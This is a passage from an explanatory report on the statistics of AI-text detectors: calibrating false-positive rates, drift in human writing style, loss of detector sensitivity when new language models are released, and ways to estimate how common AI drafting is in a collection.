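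(Like the false-positive rate, the p-value isn't the chance that a person wrote a flagged essay.)

With separate thresholds for each length, Janga and Zhan's detectors flagged 5% of human passages at every length, on average over 300 random splits of the data. Such thresholds can also improve sensitivity. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, long human texts had high scores, so a single threshold strict enough to avoid flagging them missed many short machine texts. At a 1% false-positive rate, length-specific thresholds raised the sensitivity of Binoculars from 50.2% to 75.8% on the MAGE benchmark, and from 80.8% to 86.3% on the researchers' own dataset.

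The guarantee covers only the average over whatever texts went into the calibration. Janga and Zhan's gap between Wikipedia (13.2%) and news (0.8%) appeared even though the threshold was specific to that length. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, calibrated separately for eight kinds of writing, including news, law and medicine, using human text from before November 2022. With a target of 1%, the measured false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 2.7%, and sensitivity from 83% to 99%. (The rates look like fractions of 150 texts, in which case 2.7% is only four flags.)

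Each extra category also needs its own baseline of human texts. A 1% false-positive target requires at least 99 texts, and many more for a reliable result. In Janga and Zhan's simulations with 100 calibration texts, the actual false-positive rate ranged from almost zero to 3.7%. Six length bands, eight genres and two groups of writers would make 96 combinations, which would require 96,000 texts at 1,000 each. Guaranteeing a 1% rate for one person would require at least 99 of that person's earlier texts.

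### What equal rates cost

To give both groups in the journal example a 1% false-positive rate, we would need a stricter threshold for the group with the higher rate and a looser one for the other. We can estimate the effect on sensitivity by assuming that human and machine scores follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| | Low-rate authors | High-rate authors |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity with one threshold | 70% | 70% |
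| Sensitivity with separate thresholds | 78% | 44% |
| φ with one threshold | 6% | 39% |
| φ with separate thresholds | 10% | 17% |

The high-rate authors get 9 false flags instead of 45, but the detector now misses more than half of the machine-drafted manuscripts in their group. Honest authors in both groups are now equally likely to be flagged, but a flag is still more likely to be false in the high-rate group, because the detector makes fewer correct flags there.

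Reducing the differences between groups, rather than removing them, may sacrifice less accuracy. Jung and colleagues did this by setting separate thresholds according to features such as length and writing style. Across nine detectors, the differences shrank by 27.4% while accuracy fell by only 0.005%. Most of the disparity remained, however, and overall accuracy can stay nearly the same even when a detector misses more AI-drafted text at a strict threshold.

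### When nobody knows the group

An editor can count a text's words with software and usually identify its genre, but can't tell from the text whether its author grew up speaking English or paid for editing. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) presents a detector tested partly on student essays, but its error rates for different groups of students are unknown because the essays had no demographic labels. An institution could ask people which group they belong to, but if the answer affected the threshold, some would have a reason to lie.

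When a user doesn't specify the kind of writing, Zhou and colleagues' program calculates a p-value for each of the eight kinds and reports the largest, so it flags a text only if the score would be unusual for a human writer in all eight. The same approach would work for groups of writers if the researchers had a separate baseline for each group.

The journal would then apply the high-rate authors' stricter threshold to everybody. The false-positive rate would be 1% for those authors and about 0.06% for the others, but sensitivity would fall from 70% to 44% across the journal. Writers from a group without a baseline could still have a false-positive rate well above 1%.

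### Declining to judge

Some texts are so short that no threshold works well. Janga and Zhan propose that a detector report insufficient evidence at lengths where it catches too little machine text. This decision depends only on length, not on the score, so it doesn't change the false-positive rate for the texts the detector does classify.

The study set thresholds at 5% false positives and required a detector to catch at least 80% of machine text at a given length. None of the three detectors tested met that requirement at any length up to 200 tokens. With the minimum lowered to 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens qualified, catching 59%. The study estimates from the log-likelihood scores that the log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%. The same formula gives about 1,800 tokens for a 1% false-positive rate. Both figures are extrapolations that assume the scores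 of longer texts behave like those at 200 tokens.

A detector that abstains on short texts protects people who write brief answers or reviews from accusations based on weak evidence, but it doesn't help someone whose long essays resemble machine text. Its estimates of AI use also leave out short texts, and people may use AI more or less often for those than for long ones.

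## Do people still write as they did before 2022?

If human style has drifted since 2022, the false-positive rate (α) measured on a pre-AI baseline is out of date. The current rate is the hardest error rate to check because it requires recent text that people certainly wrote themselves, and there is no easy source of it. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, call this problem "human-authorship indeterminacy".

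*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on published abstracts. Neither flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. The new flags could be correct, or scientists could have begun to write in a way that triggers the detectors, so the paper doesn't count them as confirmed false positives.

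### A test on years without AI

Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, avoided this problem by simulating it with older writing. They imagined that language models had become common just after 2010, so that detectors had to learn human style from 2010 abstracts. They then ran the detectors on arXiv abstracts from even-numbered years up to 2020, when almost no text was machine-written. For the machine-written examples, four current language models summarised real abstracts and wrote new ones from the summaries.

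One method, a widely used estimator, infers the machine-written share of a collection from its word frequencies. It estimated that machines wrote 2.3% of sentences in human-written abstracts from 2010 and 15.1% in those from 2020. A researcher who subtracted the 2010 figure as a baseline would have attributed 12.8% of the 2020 sentences to machines.

Ordinary changes in vocabulary can make human writing look partly machine-written. Suppose a word appears in 2% of human sentences and 10% of machine-written ones, and ten years later people use it in 3% of their sentences. An estimator still set to the 2% rate would attribute an eighth of the new human text to machines, because a mix of seven human sentences for every machine-written one would also average 3% at the old rates.

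Changes in the other direction probably aren't common enough to cancel this out. Language models learn from fairly recent text, and Anderson and colleagues note that many of the words the models overuse were already becoming more popular before 2022. The people writing may also have changed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers at a conference on human–computer interaction, points out that a shift in word frequencies can reflect both changes in how people write and changes in who is writing.

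In most studies of AI use, the gap between the baseline and the new text is much shorter than ten years. If the drift in Ren and colleagues' test was steady, a four-year gap would add about five percentage points to the estimate. An error of that size would matter little to an estimate of 40%, but it could account for nearly all of an estimate of 6%.

### Methods that drifted less

Ren and colleagues also tested classifiers that label one sentence at a time.

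| Classifier | Human text it learned from | Human sentences flagged, 2010 | Human sentences flagged, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | labelled 2010 text | 14.1% | 26.6% |
| Adaptive, with old labels | labelled 2010 text and unlabelled text from the test year | 8.9% | 14.1% |
| Adaptive, without old labels | unlabelled text from the test year | 9.8% | 10.2% |

(The rates are high partly because single sentences contain little evidence and the cutoff was a score of 0.5, not a threshold chosen to limit false flags.)

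The adaptive classifier in the last row uses known machine-written text and an unlabeled mix of human and machine-written sentences from the year under study. It treats sentences in the mix that differ from the known machine text as current human writing, so it doesn't depend on people still writing as they did in 2010.

This method was worse at recognising machine text. The machine-written sentences in the pile came from the same four models as the labelled examples, which a monitor couldn't arrange in practice. The method would also have trouble with people who had started to write like a language model.

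Ren and colleagues then trained classifiers on 2020 text and ran them on abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The standard classifiers estimated an increase in AI use more than three times as large as the adaptive one did. Ren and colleagues think the lower estimate is closer to the truth. The placebo results support this, and Pangram also gave a low estimate, but a classifier that misses machine text would give a low estimate too.

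### Words that people have picked up from AI

Human style may have changed faster since 2022, because people now read a lot of machine-written text and may imitate it. In an experiment reported in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI suggestion wrote answers closer to it in wording and structure, even when they didn't copy it.

People can keep using an AI's words after the conversation ends. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly favoured one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 of them had noticed the pattern. The experiment doesn't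 show whether the habit lasts for days or months.

To look for a lasting change, the researchers turned to podcasts. The latest version of their study covers 824,634 episodes up to April 2026. They kept only unscripted conversation, in which speakers can't paste in a chatbot's words. For each word that ChatGPT uses unusually often, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unrelated words whose combined use had tracked that word's use before ChatGPT's release. The control estimates how common the word would have been without ChatGPT.

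In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). It was about 30% more common in education and business podcasts, but 7% less common in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts and eight less common.

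Use of "delve" then fell. In the last six months of the data, it was 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample of podcasts on all topics. The decline began around the time "delve" became widely known as a sign of AI writing. If people avoid such words, a detector that relies on them may now flag human writing less often than it did before ChatGPT. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed popular, so the effect on a detector depends on its word list.

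Anderson and colleagues found a smaller change in 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. They compared episodes from before 2022 with episodes from 2023 to 2025. Based on their word counts, use of 20 AI-associated words rose by a weighted average of about 16%. Use of synonyms for those words rose by only about 2%, which was not statistically significant.

This may not be the influence of AI. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the words might have become more common anyway, and that "align" may have risen because people now talk about aligning AI with human values. The mix of speakers also changed. Lex Fridman's long-running show supplied 21% of the earlier words and 31% of the later ones.

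Yakura and colleagues answer the first objection better. They repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, and found practically no average acceleration in the use of words ChatGPT favours. Something therefore changed around the time of the actual release, although ChatGPT may have somewhat influenced the control words too.

Even a large percentage increase in a rare word's frequency has little effect on a single document. In the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, "delve" went from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. At those rates, the chance that it appears in a 1,000-word text rises from about 0.3% to 0.4%. A detector that combines the counts of many words could be more sensitive to such changes, especially if the same people adopt several of the words.

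Imitation is harder to rule out as the cause of small changes in a collection's average. In Cohen-Sasson's court complaints, marker words became 5.8% more common, compared with 16% in unscripted speech. The word lists and speakers differ, but imitation could plausibly explain a 5.8% rise. It is a much less likely explanation for the distinct group of complaints that scored high on all three measures.

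### Drafting, editing or imitation

A rising score can therefore have at least three causes, which affect the count of false flags differently.

| Cause | Who worded the text | Likely effect on scores | Is a flag correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafting | a language model | large increases in some texts | yes |
| AI editing | a person, then a model | small or large increases, depending on the edit and the detector | only if the monitor counts edited text |
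| Imitation | a person who has picked up a model's style | small increases in many texts | no |

For a monitor looking only for drafting, editing probably causes many more false flags than imitation does.

In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), the detector GLTR flagged 6.8% of human texts, but 40.9% after GPT-4o had made "extremely minor" edits. Among the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the versions that a language model had lightly revised, and GPTZero flagged 38% of those revisions. A rise in flags at a journal could come largely from authors who asked a model to tidy their English.

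The manuscripts that Park and colleagues studied may contain some evidence that writing has changed since 2022. Human editing lowered the flag rate of the detector MAGE by 13 percentage points before ChatGPT, but by only three points from 2023 on. The effect of editing on three other detectors also shrank to less than a third of its earlier size, perhaps because language models have already polished many of the manuscripts that editors now receive.

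The size of a change in a word's use and the context in which the word appears can both help to tell imitation from AI use. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the rate of "suggest" in student reports had more than quintupled, a far bigger change than the typical one in speech. The paper also treats phrases such as "underscored by an F-test" as strong evidence of AI use, since statistics students would not normally describe a test that way.

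News writing is harder to interpret. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that AI-associated words had become more common in news while matched comparison words had not. Journalists may have picked up the words themselves, or they may have used AI to write the articles.

Consulting a model also appears to change writing less than having it write the text. In a randomised trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by heavy AI users formed a distinct cluster, while essays by people who only asked for advice or used the model like a search engine were closer to unaided writing. The trial compared the essays' meaning rather than their style, so a stylometric detector might not separate the groups in the same way.

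### Older years

A placebo test is the simplest way to check for drift, because it needs only an archive and a detector. The test should span the same number of years as the real study. A monitor who calibrates on 2021 and studies text from 2026 could set a threshold that flags 1% of text from 2016 and apply it to text from 2021. If it flags 2% of the 2021 text, five years of ordinary drift were enough to double α.

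Testing detectors on older text also helps identify risky settings. In Isley and colleagues' study of pre-ChatGPT admissions essays, GPTZero's very low false-positive rate rose roughly tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels as flags and accepted less confident results.

However, a test on writing from before ChatGPT can't detect any change that ChatGPT caused. The archive shows how fast human style changed before then, and people imitating or avoiding AI wording would add to that change.

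### New text from supervised writers

The most direct check is to watch people write something new and run the detector on it. Contractor and Reyes (2026) did this as part of a study of learning, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. In spring 2025, 211 Middlebury College students wrote essays in proctored computer labs. Some could use AI, while the others could use the web but not AI. A week later, the students wrote a second essay without AI or any other resources.

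Pangram classified 6.6% of the AI-forbidden group's text as AI-generated in the first session, but only 0.3% in the second. Contractor and Reyes suggest that the 6.6% reflects a mixture of forbidden AI use, false positives and students whose natural style resembles AI writing. If natural style were the main reason, the detector should have flagged the same students again a week later. Forbidden AI use seems more likely, or perhaps borrowing from AI-written text on the web. But the second essay also differed in that students had only 20 minutes and wrote from memory.

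More than 80% of Middlebury students used AI at the time, so these writers had plenty of opportunity to pick up its style. The 0.3% is therefore good evidence that imitation had not made Pangram unreliable for them. It is a less precise estimate of α because it comes from only 102 essays. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of essays would still have about a one-in-eight chance of flagging none of the 102.

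The result was similar for professional writers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, commissioned excerpts of up to 450 words from graduates of creative-writing programs. At a strict threshold, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of them. Supervision matters less here, because secret AI use could only have added flags and there were none. But the writers were imitating well-known authors, so they may not have written as they usually do.

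Both studies used commercial neural detectors, so their results don't apply to a score based on sentence lengths and marker words. To check Cohen-Sasson's score, for instance, researchers would need people without legal training to draft new complaints under supervision.

Collecting enough of this text is expensive. Contractor and Reyes paid $50 to each student who attended both sessions. At that price, 1,000 unaided essays would cost $50,000, not counting proctors' wages. A sample of that size still gives only a rough estimate of α. Ren and colleagues add that paid writing differs from ordinary writing, so even a large sample might give the wrong rate for the collection under study.

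### Groups with little reason to use AI

A monitor can also look for drift in a group that probably uses AI less. Yakura and colleagues used sports podcasts for this comparison, and Cohen-Sasson used court forms. If scores rise equally in the monitored group and the comparison group, a general change in language is a better explanation than AI use.

According to figures in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), an estimated 22% of content in computer science papers was AI-modified by September 2024, compared with 9% in mathematics. If nobody in mathematics used AI and drift was the same in both fields, the true figure for computer science would be about 13%.

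Both assumptions may be wrong. Mathematics papers, like the court forms, probably involve some AI use, so the subtraction may remove too much. Computer scientists probably read more AI-written text than mathematicians and may imitate it more, in which case the subtraction removes too little. A comparison group can show how much everyone's language has changed, but it will miss imitation concentrated among the people who use AI most.

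## What happens when new language models replace old ones?

A pre-AI baseline measures how often the detector flags human text (α), but not how much machine-drafted text it catches (β). This sensitivity depends on which models people use and can drop sharply when they switch to a new one. The flagged share can then fall even while AI use rises.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts a year, and its detector flags 1% of the human-written ones. In the first year, authors draft 200 manuscripts with a model whose text the detector flags 90% of the time. In the second year, they draft 100 with that model and 200 with a new one, whose text the detector flags only 10% of the time.

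| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts drafted with the old model | 200 | 100 |
| Manuscripts drafted with the new model | 0 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 110 |
| False flags | 8 | 7 |
| Flagged share (q) | 18.8% | 11.7% |
| Sensitivity (β) | 90% | 37% |
| False-positive share (φ) | 4% | 6% |

AI use rises by half, but the flagged share falls by more than a third. An editor who uses the old sensitivity to correct for missed text would report that AI use fell from 20% to 12%.

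The editor's upper limit on false flags doesn't depend on β, so it would still hold. For the second year the limit is 8%, and the true share is 6%.

### Twenty-three versions in three years

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured how sensitivity changes from one model version to the next. They had 23 model versions rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published between 2009 and 2018. OpenAI released 14 of the versions, Alibaba five and Meta four, between June 2023 and August 2026.

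Each model first reduced an abstract to bullet points and then wrote a new abstract from them. The findings were therefore human but the wording was the model's. (Light AI editing leaves a different trace, so these results may not apply to it.)

The researchers trained detectors based on RoBERTa, a small language model, to distinguish the rewrites from the originals. They trained each detector on 3,164 papers and tested it on 791 others. Before training, they converted typographic details such as curly quotation marks to plain characters in every text to stop the detectors from relying on them.

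They set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts, using 30,925 other papers from the same journal and years. (The combined screens described below used all of these papers, and the other tests used a random 5,000.)

| Detector trained on rewrites by | Rewrites caught |
|---|---|
| The version under test | 99.9% (median of 23 versions) |
| That version and the same company's earlier ones | 99.3% (median of 23 versions) |
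| Earlier versions only, excluding the two cases below | 95.4% (median of 18 versions) |
| Earlier versions only, tested on GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Earlier versions only, tested on Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |

The sharpest drop in detection came when Meta moved from its Llama models to its new Muse family. A detector trained on two older Llama versions caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4 Maverick. With Maverick added to its training data, it caught only 3.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the next Meta model in the study. Someone monitoring the detector would have had no reason to expect this drop from the Maverick result.

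Sensitivity to newer models depended on more than how much later they came out. A detector trained only on Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model from 2024, still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which came out nearly two years later. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any version from GPT-5 onward.

A looser threshold helped only partly. When Nakajima and Mizuno raised the allowed rate of false flags on human abstracts from 1% to 5%, the detectors trained on earlier versions caught 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites but only 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's.

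A detector that uses only word frequencies, which is closer to traditional stylometry, caught a median of 92.9% of rewrites when trained on the version under test. When trained on earlier versions, it caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. The drops also appeared in smaller tests with two other prompts, so they don't seem to be specific to one prompt.

Detectors trained only on the newest models can miss text from older ones, which people still use. Detectors trained on any one of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

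Sensitivity can fall below the false-positive rate. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human abstracts, the ready-made detector Binoculars flagged none of GPT-5's 3,955 rewrites. At a journal that relied on Binoculars, the flagged share would fall as authors switched from unaided writing to GPT-5, and the net flagged share would be negative.

### Vocabulary as a warning sign

Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors transferred poorly between models with different vocabularies. For each version, they pooled all the rewrites and calculated how often each word appeared. They then compared pairs of versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance that we can write in terms of entropy:

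JSD = H(mix) − ½ [H(A) + H(B)]

H(A) and H(B) are the entropies of the two versions' word frequencies, and H(mix) is the entropy of the average of those frequencies. The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the versions have no words in common.

Suppose two models use only the words "show" and "reveal". Model A writes "show" 75% of the time, and model B writes it 25% of the time. Each has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Averaging their word frequencies gives an even split, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the distance between the models is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

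For each of the 253 pairs among the 23 versions, the researchers tested the detector trained on each version against the other version's rewrites and averaged the two results. The rank correlation between this average and the vocabulary distance was −0.85, so detectors usually worked worse when the vocabularies were further apart. The correlation was still −0.80 after the researchers controlled for the time between releases, the companies involved and the length of the rewrites. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions that caused the collapses, were also the furthest in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors.

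A monitor can calculate this distance from a sample of the new model's text, without training a detector or knowing how the model works. But the study includes only two collapses, too few to establish what distance is dangerous, so the measure is better for deciding which models to test first than which to skip.

### How false flags add up across detectors

A monitor could respond to each release by training another detector and keeping the old ones. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated this with 23 detectors, one for each version, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. Together, the detectors caught at least 98.6% of every version's rewrites. They also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, although each detector's own threshold was set to flag only 1%.

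If the 23 detectors made their errors independently, the screen would wrongly flag 20.6% of human abstracts (1 − 0.99²³). If they all made the same errors, it would flag 1%. It actually flagged about 12% because the errors partly overlap. At 1% each, the detectors produce about 23 false flags per 100 human abstracts, so each wrongly flagged abstract set off about two detectors on average.

Suppose a journal uses this screen on 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of them machine-drafted. It would catch nearly all 100 but also flag about 107 of the 900 that people wrote, so more than half of its flags would be false. An editor who thought the whole screen had a 1% false-positive rate would calculate that at most 4% of those flags were false.

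The solution is to calibrate the screen as a whole:

1. Convert each detector's score for a text into a percentile among its scores for the baseline abstracts.
2. Take the highest of the 23 percentiles as the text's combined score.
3. Set the threshold so that 1% of the baseline abstracts have a combined score above it.

With this threshold, the screen flagged 1.1% of new human abstracts and caught a median of 99.3% of rewrites, but its sensitivity to Muse-Glimmer fell from 98.6% to 83.6%.

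The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a monitor runs two commercial detectors and counts a document if either one flags it. If each has a 1% false-positive rate, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%.

### One detector for every model

Another option is to train a single detector on text from all the models. Nakajima and Mizuno's pooled detector flagged 0.8% of human abstracts and caught a median of 97.2% of rewrites. But it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included text from that model. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone missed 2.6%.

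The pooled detector was trained on only one rewrite of each paper, so it had relatively few examples from any one model. Training on all the available rewrites didn't reliably help. The detector trained that way missed between 10.7% and 74.7% of Muse-Glimmer rewrites, depending on which papers were in the training set.

Training a detector on models from several companies can still help it catch text from a model that comes out later. A detector trained on all 22 earlier versions caught 42.5% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while one trained only on Meta's earlier versions caught 3.8%. But for GPT-5, adding other companies' models made practically no difference.

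The researchers also tested a commercial detector, Pangram 3.3.2, on 5,000 human abstracts and 400 rewrites from each version. The table compares it with the other screens.

| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own 1% threshold | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors, calibrated as one screen | 1.1% | 16.4% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 33.8% |
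| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0.02% (1 of 5,000) | 79.8% |

Pangram missed only 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites. Pangram 3.3.2 came out nine months after GPT-5 and three months before Muse-Glimmer, so its developers could have trained it on text from GPT-5 but not from Muse-Glimmer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Pangram's misses across the 23 versions weren't clearly related to release date.

The share of rewrites that Pangram missed also varied by field, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. If authors in both fields used these models equally, someone comparing the flagged shares would conclude that AI use was about a quarter lower in the health sciences.

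### Commercial detectors and the newest models

Other researchers have also found that Pangram misses text from new models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram flagged only 34% of the model's scientific abstracts as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pangram did much better after an update in May. Before that update, the company had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text, and the researchers suggest that differences in prompts or text length might explain the gap. Anyone monitoring a collection of texts therefore can't assume that a detector maker's figure applies to it.

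*SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested the next major version, Pangram 4, on passages that models had written for mathematical papers. Given the papers' source code, Pangram 4 caught 80% of prose passages by five leading models. It caught 23% of those by GPT-6 Astra and 25% of those by Claude Opus 5.5, two models that came out while the researchers were preparing their study. These figures come from about 100 passages per model, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

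The researchers' own detectors also lost sensitivity. The researchers retrained them with text from the two new models, which made up about 1.5% of the training data. One detector then caught 79% of GPT-6 Astra's mathematical proofs, up from 40%, but its sensitivity to Claude Opus 5.5's prose stayed at about 42%. It flagged none of the human passages in these tests before or after retraining, so measuring only false flags would not have revealed the lost sensitivity.

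At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a classifier that used simple stylometric features, such as sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary, caught only 1.4% of the five leading models' prose.

Detector updates can restore sensitivity, at least on some texts. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents and flagged no human-written ones. The documents were different from those in *SnapJudge*, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the update.

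Sensitivity also depends on what people ask a model to write. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors, as they were in June 2026, on 495 human passages from before 2022 and on passages by three leading models. The models wrote some passages in response to a plain request and others in a particular author's style.

| Detector | Human passages flagged (of 495) | Plain AI passages missed (of 297) | AI passages in an author's style missed (of 297) |
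|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 (1%) | 32 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 (4%) | 1 (0.3%) | 53 (18%) |

Scientific writing was the hardest for all three detectors, which missed between 24% and 29% of the scientific passages written in an author's style. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 such passages that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. By contrast, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false flags were on fiction.

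A detector that flagged none of 495 human passages could plausibly still flag as much as 0.7% of human text, or somewhat more because the passages came from only 99 authors.

If a monitor measured Pangram's sensitivity on text generated from plain requests, it would get 100%. But if the AI-written papers in a collection were as hard to detect as the scientific passages written in an author's style, Pangram would detect 75% of them, and the monitor would underestimate AI use by about a quarter.

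### What to recheck at each release

These checks may become more frequent. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through the papers that used them as research tools. Models released in 2019 took about four years to reach peak use, while those released in 2023 took about a year and a half. The time a model's use stayed above half its peak shrank by 23% with each later release year. The study excluded writing assistance, where turnover could be faster or slower.

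When a new model comes out, a monitor should check:

- **Sensitivity to the new model.** The monitor can have it write texts of the kind under study and count how many the detector flags at the current threshold. With 400 texts, the estimate should be within about five percentage points of the true figure for that kind of text and prompt.
- **Sensitivity to older models.** This matters most after retraining, which can reduce a detector's ability to catch text from models that people still use.
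- **The false-positive rate, if the detector has changed.** A new language model doesn't affect how an unchanged detector scores old human text, but retraining, an update or an additional detector can. Pangram reported that version 3.3 lowered its overall false-positive rate but slightly raised the rate for human text that had been through Google Translate.
- **Figures for earlier years.** If the detector has changed, the monitor should run the new version on the old documents too. Otherwise, a change in the detector could look like a change in AI use. It helps to do this while both versions are available. According to The Decoder, Pangram kept version 3 available until 30 September 2026, after it had released version 4.

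Even with these checks, a monitor may not know how many people use each model. In the second year of the journal example, the editor could measure the detector's sensitivity as 90% for the old model and 10% for the new one. If authors used only the old model, a flagged share of 11.7% would mean that 12% of manuscripts were machine-drafted. If nearly all the machine-drafted manuscripts came from the new model, the flagged share could be the same even if every manuscript were machine-drafted.

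## How can AI use be measured when no document's origin is known?

An editor who doesn't know which models authors use can't be sure how much AI text a detector misses, but may still want to know how common AI drafting is. Researchers have tried several ways to estimate this. Each relies on the assumption that some fact about human or machine writing found outside the collection also holds within it, and gives a wrong answer if that assumption is false.

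### Subtracting the baseline

The 4.4% that Brooks and colleagues reported for new Wikipedia articles in August 2024 is a lower bound on AI use only if the detector's false-positive rate stayed the same. It may not have, because editors had spent years polishing the old articles used as the baseline. Old articles with more edits had slightly higher AI scores, so editing probably added false flags to the baseline, which would make the 4.4% too low.

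A single contributor can also change the result. On Italian Wikipedia, one person translated 57 new articles from French, and Binoculars flagged all of them while GPTZero flagged none. These articles made up 1.9% of the study's 3,003 new Italian articles, and whether they count as AI use depends on how the monitor defines it.

In the same study, GPTZero gave a score of at least 0.5 to fewer than 1% of United Nations press releases from before 2022, but to 12.5% of those from 2023 and up to 20% of those from 2024. Brooks and colleagues suggest that translation into English could account for some of the rise.

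### Fitting a mixture of word frequencies

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated AI use in peer reviews without flagging individual reviews. It modeled the reviews as a mixture of human and machine sentences and estimated the proportions that best fit the adjectives in them.

1. In reviews from before ChatGPT, count the share of sentences that contain each adjective. Call this h(t) for adjective t.
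2. Give a language model the same papers and reviewing instructions, and count the share of its sentences that contain each adjective. Call this m(t).
3. For each new sentence x, calculate P(x), the probability that a person would use exactly the adjectives it contains. This is h(t) multiplied over the adjectives in the sentence, times 1 − h(t) multiplied over all the others. Calculate Q(x), the probability for the machine, in the same way from m(t).
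4. Find the prevalence π that makes the following sum as large as possible:

L(π) = Σ log[(1 − π)P(x) + πQ(x)]

Suppose the only adjective is "meticulous", and it appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of machine ones. If 200 of 10,000 new sentences (2%) contain it, the sum is largest when π is 10%, because a mix of 90% human and 10% machine sentences would contain the word at that 2% rate. With one word, the method gives the same answer as the Rogan–Gladen formula does when the word is used as the detector.

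Checking several adjectives gives more evidence than checking one. If a second adjective had the same two rates, a sentence containing both would be 121 times as likely in machine writing as in human writing. Multiplying the ratios this way assumes that adjectives occur independently within each kind of writing, which is only roughly true.

Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had written or substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024 and 16.9% of those for EMNLP 2023. They found no significant sign of AI use in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. Estimated use was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, as we would expect if hurried reviewers turned to ChatGPT. These figures describe roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release and are now mainly of historical interest.

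The method depends on both sets of word frequencies still being accurate. A change in human vocabulary can be mistaken for AI use, as it was in the placebo test by Ren and colleagues. The method can also underestimate AI use when models' vocabulary changes. In the example, if newer models wrote 20% of sentences and used "meticulous" in only 6% of them, the word would still appear in 2% of all sentences, and the estimate would still be 10%.

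### Counting excess words

Researchers can also estimate AI use without any examples of machine writing. They choose words that language models use unusually often, project the words' frequency from their pre-2022 trend, and measure how far actual use exceeds the projection. If the projection is that 4% of abstracts will contain at least one of the words, and 14% do, then at least 10% of abstracts were written with AI help. The true share is higher if some AI-assisted abstracts contain none of the words.

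This method is accurate only if the earlier trend in word use continued among human writers. The estimate can be too high if a research topic becomes fashionable or people pick up a model's vocabulary, and too low if people delete the best-known AI words from their drafts.

The result also depends on which writing habits researchers count. Pew Research Center counted several of them in English-language web pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The table gives six-month averages of uses per 10,000 words.

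| | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 words and phrases typical of AI | 11.9 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" and similar | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Counting only the words would suggest that AI use grew quickly in 2023 and then stopped growing, but with em dashes alone the growth would seem to start after early 2024. Newer models may write differently, or writers may have become wary of the words. The mix of pages also changed, and the word list includes ordinary words such as "key" and "significant", which could become more common for reasons unrelated to AI.

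### Comparing with a control group

A control group, like the court forms or the sports podcasts, removes changes in writing that affect everyone.

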